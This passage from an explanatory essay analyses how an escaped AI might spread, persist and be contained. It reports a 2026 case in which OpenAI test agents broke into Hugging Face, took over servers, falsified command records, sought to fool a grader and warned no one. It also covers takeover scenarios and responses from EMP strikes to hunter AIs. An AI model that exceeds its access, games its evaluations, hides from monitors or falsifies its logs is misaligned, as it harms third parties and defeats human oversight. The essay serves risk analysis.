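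Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that they had told the programs to spread, and that the target machines didn't ask for a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and even so it failed to show what the headline claimed. Anthropic called the result an "upper bound on real-world success". The missing password matters more than the instruction to spread when the AI is a misaligned superintelligence, which by assumption would want to survive. Palisade's agents did have to break in, but into machines with ample hardware and planted weaknesses. Anthropic says it hasn't publicly demonstrated a worm that spreads by itself among real household devices, and according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026),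 its tests didn't show replication through commercial data centres either.

### Growth and removal

Anthropic expects a network of this kind to double every few days, and people would be removing copies in the meantime. If nothing else limits it, the number of copies after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/T} \times (1-m)^t$$

where $N_0$ is the starting number, $T$ is the doubling time in days when nobody interferes, and $m$ is the share of copies that people remove each day. Ten copies that double every 2 days reach 100,000 in about 27 days. Removing a fifth of them every day slows the doubling to 5.6 days but doesn't stop it.

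| Share removed each day | Doubling time | Time from 10 copies to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 days | 27 days |
| 10% | 2.9 days | 38 days |
| 20% | 5.6 days | 75 days |
| 25% | 11.8 days | 156 days |
| 30% | none, the number shrinks | never |

The break-even point is a little over 29% a day, and small differences near it matter a great deal. Someone who removed 25% a day might feel close to winning, but the number of copies would still be growing. At 30%, the population halves only every 69 days, so it would take about three years to get from 100,000 copies to one.

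The break-even point is lower if the AI spreads more slowly. In Anthropic's tests, a small model needed 28 to 51 hours just to get another model running on cheap hardware, and a larger one needed 71 to 150 hours. Doubling every 2 days is roughly the fast end of that range. If the AI doubled every 6 days, at the slow end, removing 11% a day would be enough.

The cleanup of Mirai, a 2016 botnet that got into devices mostly through default passwords, gives some idea of how fast people have removed software that spreads itself. According to the Russian report *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), internet providers that isolated infected networks cleaned up 92% of the infections there in 14 days, or about 16.5% a day if the pace was steady. Cleanup at that rate would outpace an AI that doubled every 4 days, but one that doubled every 3 days would keep growing, with a doubling time of about two weeks.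 Anthropic measured speeds both above and below the break-even point, so Mirai's record doesn't settle whether cleanup would outpace an escaped AI. The comparison also assumes that providers everywhere would act as those ones did.

Splitting a model across many devices makes each copy more fragile. Suppose a copy needs all 15 of its TV boxes, and people clean or unplug 5% of infected boxes a day. The chance that all 15 last the day is 46%, so more than half the copies would break. Even a 2.3% daily loss of boxes would break enough copies to cancel growth with a 2-day doubling time. An AI could keep spare boxes to replace lost ones, but each copy would then need more boxes, so the AI would run fewer copies.

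All of these calculations assume a fixed removal rate, but the removal rate is where an AI worm would differ most from older worms. WannaCry, which spread in 2017, relied on one software flaw, and patching it could halt the worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm that makes a separate plan for each target and runs its AI on the machines it has captured, so patching one flaw wouldn't stop it. Import AI (2026) puts the chance that a full attack succeeds at about 37% for an AI worm from this year's research. That is unreliable against a single target, but a worm can move on to another machine when an attack fails.

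This flexibility requires large files, and Anthropic expects an AI worm to spread more slowly than some conventional malware. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses, so a method that removes one may remove many. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a way around this, in which a model writes the program and training text that produce its offspring instead of copying its weights. The offspring could then vary and evolve. Most of the paper's experiments used models with between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, which are small enough to retrain in every generation. Training a large model from scratch would take far more hardware than running it.

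### A limit on copies and a limit on harm

The number of machines an escaped AI controls limits how many copies of itself it can run. Ten copies of Anthropic's 15-box model, doubling every 2 days with nobody interfering, would fill the Kimwolf-sized fleet in just over 27 days, and growth would stop at 133,000 copies. The limit would be lower on slower or better-defended devices. For a model that needs 32 data-centre chips per copy, it would depend on how many such chips the AI could rent or steal.

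So there is an upper limit on the number of copies, and people could estimate it roughly in advance. A bomb's energy determines most of the damage it can do, but the number of copies determines only how much thinking an AI can do at once. The damage depends on what that thinking is used for. A single copy that gained access to the controls of a power grid, or persuaded someone to release a pathogen, could cause a disaster, while a thousand copies writing spam would only be a nuisance.

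This limit also holds only until the AI reaches better machines, and an AI that nobody removes can keep looking for them for years, even with only 40 chips' worth of computing power. Anthropic warns that future systems could use a network of cheap devices to break into data centres, and one success there could provide more computing power than all the TV boxes together.

A lower limit on the AI's computing power still helps defenders. An AI with the power of 40 H100s can't run a large research programme, and its share of the world's compute, the measure Barak's argument uses, is tiny. To win, it would have to find an attack that took far fewer resources than the defence against it, or get humans to do most of the work.

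An AI would stop depending on people if it could run its own power supply and replace its own chips, the condition Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Power is the more urgent need. Without operators and repair crews, most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, and backup generators would run out of fuel. Chips wear out much more slowly. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody made any more, about 60% would still be working after ten years.

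An AI could therefore survive without human help well before it could make an advanced chip. It would need robots that could keep some power stations, cooling systems and data centres running, along with a supply of fuel or enough solar panels. To grow, it would also need chip factories, which are among the most complicated things people build, but it might have a decade to get them working. This makes $t_{\text{secure}}$ in the previous section's inequality shorter than it would be if the AI had to rebuild the whole electronics industry first. The AI would still need a lot of physical equipment, and the robots would have to be in place before anybody thought to switch it off.

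## How long real escapes went unnoticed

A nuclear explosion is obvious within seconds, but an escaped AI may go unnoticed, and people can't switch it off until they know about it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had been reaching the internet for twelve days and had broken into another company before OpenAI understood what they were doing.

The other company was Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts describe the attack. The first is OpenAI's own technical report, and the second is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who argued with Barak. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

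The agents were not fully loose, because they ran on OpenAI's computers. The company could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know there was anything to stop. The case is therefore a much better test of noticing an AI than of shutting one down.

### What OpenAI missed in May and June

OpenAI tests its models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep agents off the open internet and apart from one another. In May, during training, it accidentally gave some agents tasks they couldn't finish without files they had no access to. On 12 May one of them left a note on a shared software server, asking whether any other agent had its file. Others found such notes and began leaving their own, using the server as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended.

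| What the agents did | When | Who noticed, and when | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | From 12 May, with internet access by 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw some of it around 26 May | OpenAI erased the messages on 6 July |
| Took administrator control of the shared server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, and staff found the takeover on 5 July | OpenAI shut the server down on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July |
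| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Most agents stopped on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July |
| Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | 13–19 July | OpenAI's monitoring on 19 July | OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and began rebuilding the systems |

In the first two episodes, people noticed something almost at once but didn't see how serious it was. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents kept control of the server for eight more days, until their own traffic overloaded it. OpenAI then found the takeover and fixed the flaw that had allowed it, but the leaders responsible for such incidents still didn't realise how much the agents had been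 communicating, or why it mattered.

The time to notice, $t_{\text{notice}}$ in the earlier inequality, therefore ends only when someone who can stop the AI understands what is happening. By that standard, OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice, counting from 26 May. It now accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, reporting that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

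Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anthropic may have noticed the breaches before it announced them, so they went unnoticed for at most about three months.

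### Two companies investigating one attack

When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Within about 20 hours, some were exchanging messages on the new server. By late 8 July they had started the main message board, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it over the next five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

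The agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also read private data and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction in which Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour.

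11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort serious alerts from routine ones, flagged the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on Monday. It later announced that, among other improvements, a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it also used AI agents to analyse the attack records, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused to help, because their safety rules couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that later ran the worm in Anthropic's October tests. This supports Barak's view that defenders with their own AI can keep up with an attacking AI, as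 long as that AI doesn't refuse to help.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous system was responsible but not whose model powered it. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, an alert about activity inside its own systems led OpenAI to investigate the ExploitGym agents. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials among their files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in and four days after Hugging Face had publicly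 announced it.

Hugging Face removed the attackers without knowing who they were, which is good news for containment. A victim can close the flaw, cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, but it can't stop the attacker from trying somewhere else. The agents also used an account at one other service and broke into a third party's application hosted at another. Until somebody linked these intrusions to OpenAI, each victim could only defend itself.

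### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face's lockout came after most of the attack was over. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning.

Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down. Each agent had a limited budget, but it's unlikely that so many ran out at once, and the investigators hadn't seen agents discussing a time when many of them would. They didn't examine the ends of those agents' records to confirm this, and they didn't identify the outside cause. OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so the shutdown can't have been a deliberate response to it. It may have been an ordinary technical event that happened to stop the most important attackers.

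The agents also hadn't found what they were looking for at Hugging Face, and one of the main organisers on the message board seems to have lost interest before it stopped. By 13 July, Hugging Face was dealing with a smaller, less organised group.

Some of the remaining agents were surprisingly passive when they lost access. One decided the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover, while another told the message board that its stolen password no longer worked. An AI determined to stay would probably have prepared other ways back in. The lockout is decent evidence that a competent company can remove agents like these, but it provides little evidence about removing an AI that expects someone to try.

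### Whether any could have persisted

The agents depended on models running on OpenAI's chips, like the agents in the previous section that rely on somebody else's model. These agents left a small program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched instructions every five seconds, but it would have had nothing to do once the models stopped. OpenAI could therefore have ended the whole attack by stopping the tests.

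But after OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, a new set of agents began exchanging messages again within two days, using a different feature of the server. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because the experimental model behind most of the attack had been in training while the earlier board existed, which made the idea of using the server that way more obvious to it, even after the board was erased.

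Something similar happened on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. Those agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could make new credentials at any time. Wijk and colleagues also found that later agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July and copied a method that earlier ones had invented for proving who had written a message.

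The previous section's calculations counted copies, so they don't capture this kind of persistence. Even if the number of running agents fell almost to zero, the next ones OpenAI started could pick up where the others had stopped. To contain such a group, people would have to stop the agents and also remove the group's files, stolen passwords and trained habits.

The cleanup took nine days, even though OpenAI owned the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported having shut down all work involving that family of models. OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and its descendants on 25 July, then found another version from the same family that was little used and shut it down on 29 July.

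The period from the agents' first internet access on 8 July to that last shutdown lasted 21 days. If ten copies of an AI had been running outside OpenAI on 8 July and had copied themselves, doubling in number every 2 days with nobody removing any, there would have been 640 by 20 July, when OpenAI realised what had happened, and about 14,000 by 29 July. They would have been running on machines belonging to thousands of different people, which OpenAI couldn't have turned off itself. No such growth occurred, because OpenAI had started all of the July agents.

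The evidence also has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the agents' later control of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public OpenAI model, and copies of it had taken part in the attack.

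What is known about the best-studied incident of this kind depends partly on records that the agents had learned how to falsify. In about 7% of the records, an agent had at least once made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out more convincing ones. By 19 July, agents also had enough access to change the saved messages, and OpenAI didn't make the copy that the investigators used until 20 July. The investigators think agents probably didn't alter the messages.

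### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents concluded that their task couldn't be done and looked for other ways to pass.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed that an automated grader would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the answer improperly. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were therefore looking for information that would help them fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

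This goal limited the damage. The agents had no use for Hugging Face's customers or most of its data, and Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The same access would have been much more dangerous to Hugging Face's users if the agents had wanted to spread or cause harm, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to have goals like those.

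The goal also affected how hard the agents tried to hide. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their records, but in the cases the investigators saw, they wanted to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI took twelve days to identify agents that were barely trying to hide from humans, and it would probably have taken longer if an equally capable group had been hiding from its staff. A superintelligence would be better at hiding and more interested in doing so.

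None of the 1,200 agents warned anybody. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' records and found between three and six that considered alerting a human. One of these reasoned that reporting stolen passwords was not its task. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, although many recognised that it was outside their instructions. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences.

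Barak's defence assumes that most AIs will be on the human side. OpenAI hadn't asked these agents to guard anything, so their silence doesn't show how well an AI would do as a guard. But about 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, and copies that share a fault can't be relied on to report one another. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also warns that copies can drift into misbehaviour together, and cites a case in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressuring the maintainer of an open-source program to accept malware.

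### Careless testing or a warning shot

One reading of the attack is that OpenAI ran powerful software carelessly. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on computer networks, says the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were familiar. The center mostly repeats old advice, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and making passwords expire quickly. A reader of Cotra's essay on the incident asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no connection to the internet or to one another.

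OpenAI's findings give this reading some support. The company had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, ChatGPT's instructions and software made models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own results, some preliminary, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

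Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Blaming careless testing is also less reassuring than it seems, because OpenAI had many of the clues it needed by June and carried on, and a containment plan has to work for companies that behave this way.

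Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a test so that it would pass. She had expected the investigation to find a few agents that had escaped separately. Instead, it found hundreds working together on projects that outlived individual agents, and some of them gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

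Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, by around the end of February 2027. Such a group might then take over the monitoring meant to catch it and recruit newer models as the company built them. The company would hand more of its work to those models, and governments and armies might come to depend on them too, until the group could seize power by force. She isn't sure people will get another warning this clear, because later groups could hide better and companies could cover up what they found.

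Much of the previous section's evidence about chips and home devices doesn't apply to a group hidden inside an AI company. The group wouldn't need to steal chips, pay for electricity or send huge files to other people's machines, because the staff would unknowingly supply the hardware and power. Shutting the group down would be technically easy and might take only one decision, so containment would depend almost entirely on whether anyone noticed it.

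Her 50% is an impression, and the later steps are much less certain than the first. One reader listed ways an AI might seize power, including robots, engineered disease and nuclear weapons, and thought most would not be possible within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the hidden operation by then. Even that is uncertain, because OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on the day the agents broke into its wider research systems. The last step would also face the military obstacles Steckler describes, unless armies had already given AI much more control.

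Redwood Research staff who had no part in the investigation take a position between these two. They expect companies to mostly succeed, in the near term, at stopping agents from coordinating secretly over long periods, but say the risk of a takeover depends heavily on that success.

In September, Amodei warned about agents seizing the internet and called on companies to slow development. His warning concerns agents outside the company that built them. The July attack supports him on speed, since the agents went from one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling many in less than a day. It is weaker evidence that they could have kept control, because they were running on OpenAI's chips, and an AI running on hijacked devices would have far less computing power.

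Detection could get better or worse. OpenAI plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely, and the July agents often wrote openly there about wanting to cheat. But OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during the training runs behind the incident. In one case, an agent copied a hidden answer exactly and received full credit, which reinforced the behaviour. If a company penalises only the cheating its monitors catch, training could favour agents whose cheating the monitors miss. A drop in detected incidents could then mean either that agents were cheating less or that they were hiding it better.

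## What could be done after it had spread

OpenAI ended the July incident by shutting down its own models. Nobody could do that to an AI running on thousands of other people's machines in dozens of countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could still try at that point: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and software that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

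He picked options that might work worldwide and that one government might carry out alone at short notice. He therefore left out cutting the power to particular data centres, though he thinks this would probably be better wherever people know the targets. The AI he imagines has already spread around the world and is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, which makes it harder to stop than one that still needs people.

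### Nuclear explosions in space

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and their motion produces a powerful electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse is very brief and induces a voltage in any conductor it meets. At its full strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, it puts 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which can destroy small components. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can wreck the equipment connected to them.

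Beyond a certain yield, a bigger bomb hardly strengthens the pulse, so the attacker needs more bombs. Each one has to explode less than 100 kilometres up for its pulse to reach full strength on the ground. The pulse would then cover more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three quarters of full strength over only about 100,000, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bombs, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because each one leaves the air ionised, which would weaken the next pulse until the air recovered. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be.

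The best-known real case is Starfish Prime, an American test on 9 July 1962. A 1.4-megaton warhead, about 100 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploded 400 kilometres above the Pacific. In Hawaii, some 1,450 kilometres away, the pulse knocked out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link between Kauai and the other islands. The pulse was so much stronger than expected that it drove many scientific instruments off the scale. Electrons from the explosion also formed a radiation belt around the Earth, which ruined at least six satellites over the following months. In National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space*, David Sibeck of NASA says the damage and how long it lasted came as a surprise.

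The 1962 Starfish Prime test put out three hundred streetlights in Hawaii, a modest result for a weapon that is supposed to disable a superintelligence. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Vittitoe writes that predictions of a pulse's effects range from severe destruction to no damage, and that convincing analyses supporting either extreme are rare. A Sandia conference paper with the same title attributes the blown fuses partly to the angle at which the pulse crossed each circuit, which helps explain why only some strings of lights failed. Randy Bos, who studies weapon effects at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects a pulse to disrupt some electronics but thinks general collapse is Hollywood fiction. Still, Starfish Prime exploded at least four times too high to produce a full-strength pulse, and the electronics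 of 1962 were very different from today's.

Buildings would also protect the AI's machines. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens an electromagnetic pulse about tenfold, and large data centres are often built much like that. The power lines outside are more exposed, so an attack might leave the chips intact but cut off their electricity. That would stop an AI that relied on the public grid, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and everyone trying to fight the AI.

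In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. Other countries would see the missiles rising and could not quickly tell them from a first strike. Vermeer thinks they might retaliate unless Washington had warned them and they believed the warning.

The proposed cure for one loose AI is thus a series of nuclear explosions, and people can compare its cost with the harm it is meant to stop. Let $C$ be the number of people the attack would kill, $H$ the number the AI would otherwise kill, and $q$ the chance that the attack stops the AI. The attack saves lives on average only if

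$$q \times H > C$$

Suppose an attack on the AI cut off power to a billion people and one in a thousand died as a result. That would be a million deaths, about seven times the toll at Hiroshima. If the attack had a 10% chance of working, the AI would have to be on course to kill more than 10 million people for the attack to save lives on average. If the attack also had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the threshold would rise to 110 million. These numbers are invented, but nobody could justify such an attack against an AI expected to do about as much harm as a single bomb. It makes sense only for people who already believe that the AI's harm would have no practical limit, and even they would need to think the attack was likely to work.

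An AI that expected the attack could keep spare copies in shielded places and generate its own electricity. The attack might leave it stronger relative to people, who would have lost much of their own computing and communications.

### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from coordinating. The internet has no master switch, so Vermeer considers ways to attack the systems that direct its traffic.

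One option is to use the border gateway protocol, which networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the few very large companies that run the internet's backbone withdrew all their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. In 2020 a fault at one of these companies prolonged a major outage in a similar way. But the American government would need to control almost all of these companies at once. Most are probably based abroad, and there is no published list of them.

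A government could also attack the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Its top level has 13 root servers, with nearly 2,000 copies around the world, all run by 12 organisations. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington would have a much better chance of getting them to act together. Other computers keep temporary copies of the information, though, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI wouldn't need the names if it had saved the addresses.

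Physical disconnection is harder to get around. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,000 sites, and undersea cables carry over 99% of the internet traffic between continents. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange sites and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. A 2016 estimate was that 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through data centres in one Virginia county. But satellites would still work, and so would the private links that large companies have built between their own networks. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country.

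A partial shutdown could still greatly slow the copying of a large AI. If the remaining links carried 1 megabit a second, a 2.5-terabyte model would take about 230 days to copy, while a 4.5-gigabyte model would take ten hours. Copies could still exchange short text messages with little difficulty, since these need very little capacity. The shutdown would therefore be most useful against an AI too large to run on home computers, and least useful against many small ones that had already spread.

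An internet shutdown would also hinder the defenders. Slower copying would help them, since if the number of copies doubled every 4 days instead of every 2, they would have to remove 16% of the copies a day, rather than 29%, to stop the number from growing. But they also use the internet to send out software fixes and share what they find. Payments, factories, traffic systems and armies depend on it too. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without the internet.

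### Software that fights back

Vermeer thinks purpose-built AI is more likely to work than the other options, though it is also the most speculative. His RAND colleague Edward Geist suggested "digital vermin", programs that would spread from machine to machine and waste computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. They would have to break into computers, adapt to new ones and keep up with the rogue AI as it tried to delete them. Ideally they would have a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

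The other kind is a "hunter/killer AI", which would enter the same machines as the rogue AI and remove it. The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find hardware where it could. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would have 2,500 times the computing power of the Kimwolf-sized fleet of TV boxes. This is the favourable balance Barak hopes defenders will have.

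An AI sent to hunt the rogue one would be difficult to control. Restrictions that make it safe may also make it too slow or cautious to succeed, and without them people might have a second loose AI. If both came from the same family of models, the hunter might also side with the rogue.

A small precedent is Welchia, a computer worm released in 2003 that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw both had exploited. Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was supposed to help. Vermeer can't quantify the reach of digital vermin or hunters, but in principle they could follow the AI anywhere it had left a way in. An AI that expected them would repair each machine's weaknesses after taking it over.

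Any government or company with a capable enough model could release it without asking the owners of the machines it entered, so this option is the easiest to start and probably the hardest to stop.

Vermeer suggests combining the options by using the hunters first, then shutting down the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and using nuclear pulses as a last resort. The order matters because each step interferes with the one before it. Hunters need the network to spread, and they need data centres with power. He thinks even all three might not be enough.

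### Advising the president without knowing who attacked

All of this assumes that people know they are fighting an AI. RAND used a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency to test what officials might do when they don't know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs from spring 2025. The 50 participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the American president on national security. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

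In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, with similar attacks abroad. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

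The advice depended mainly on who was behind the attack. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

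Participants therefore looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought the agents had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

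The participants also found that they had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and no secure way to talk to companies and allies if the AI had compromised the telephone network. They wanted an established private channel to Beijing. Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment the country needed.

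Four runs of a RAND scenario, in which two thirds of the players were analysts, can't show how a real government would behave. The exercise also made it too easy to identify the culprit, because the organisers told the players what it was in the second turn. In July 2026 OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents, and they weren't trying to blame anyone else. An AI that expected an investigation could plant evidence against China, and the exercise suggests that this might turn the United States and China, the two countries best able to stop it, against each other.

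### Matching the response to the incident

Most incidents would be smaller than the one in the exercise. Gruetzemacher sorts incidents by how much damage the response itself would do. He also separates incidents in which an AI deliberately works against people from accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

| Class | Scale of the response | Against a hostile AI | For an accident |
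|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre or similar site | Closer monitoring, isolating the affected systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off switches, sealed test environments, human approval at set points |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or closing networks, denying computing power, joint action by several countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting the national network |
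| 2 | Emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Turning off power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Automatic circuit breakers, like the ones that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, are suited to accidents, and people can reset them once the problem has stopped. A hostile AI would adapt to any automatic response, so Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate step by step and keep each step in place until they have checked that the danger is over. He would mostly avoid automatic triggers for Class 2 because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

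The July attack would count as Class 0, since OpenAI could stop it without outside help. Gruetzemacher thinks an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably have spread to far more than two or three, so officials might have to go from a local shutdown to national restrictions almost at once. He therefore pays special attention to the short period when a capable AI has just escaped but still depends on computers that people can identify, because a response that is easy then may be impossible a few weeks later.

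He suggests that officials should move up a class when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the stronger response would do. This rule leaves out the chance that the response fails. By the inequality above, a response with a 10% chance of working needs ten times as much harm to justify it. The rule also compares harms that arrive at different times, because an AI that is still spreading may have done almost no damage when stopping it is easiest. Officials would have to act on a forecast and ask the public to accept certain losses to prevent a disaster that had not happened yet.

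The step Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization is just as awkward, because a hostile AI could leave dormant copies to restart later. He thinks hunter AIs would be more useful at this stage than at the start, because they could search for what remained but can't cut off power or networks quickly. The surest method is to replace the affected computers and networks before reconnecting anything, but he doubts that governments would do this unless the losses were already close to threatening humanity's survival.

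### What has to exist beforehand

Today, staff can turn off a single data centre, and a company can close its own accounts and servers. Most of the stronger responses need equipment or agreements that don't yet exist.

Gruetzemacher proposes that robots should stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permit. The hardware would check the permit so that software couldn't bypass it. Chip makers could build the same kind of lock into AI chips. In an emergency, officials could stop renewing the permits, and the AI's machines would shut down without anyone having to find or signal them. The protection would arrive slowly, though, because chips made without the lock would stay in use. At the 5% yearly failure rate assumed earlier, about 77% of them would still be running after five years. An AI could also try to steal the keys or deceive the people who issue the permits.

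Engineers would also have to make networks separable before a crisis, since Vermeer thinks a quick physical disconnection would require major changes to how the internet is built. He doubts that any one country could do enough alone, so he thinks countries should agree in advance on who will disconnect what. Gruetzemacher points out that without such agreements, a country trying to stop a widely spread AI might have to violate other countries' sovereignty.

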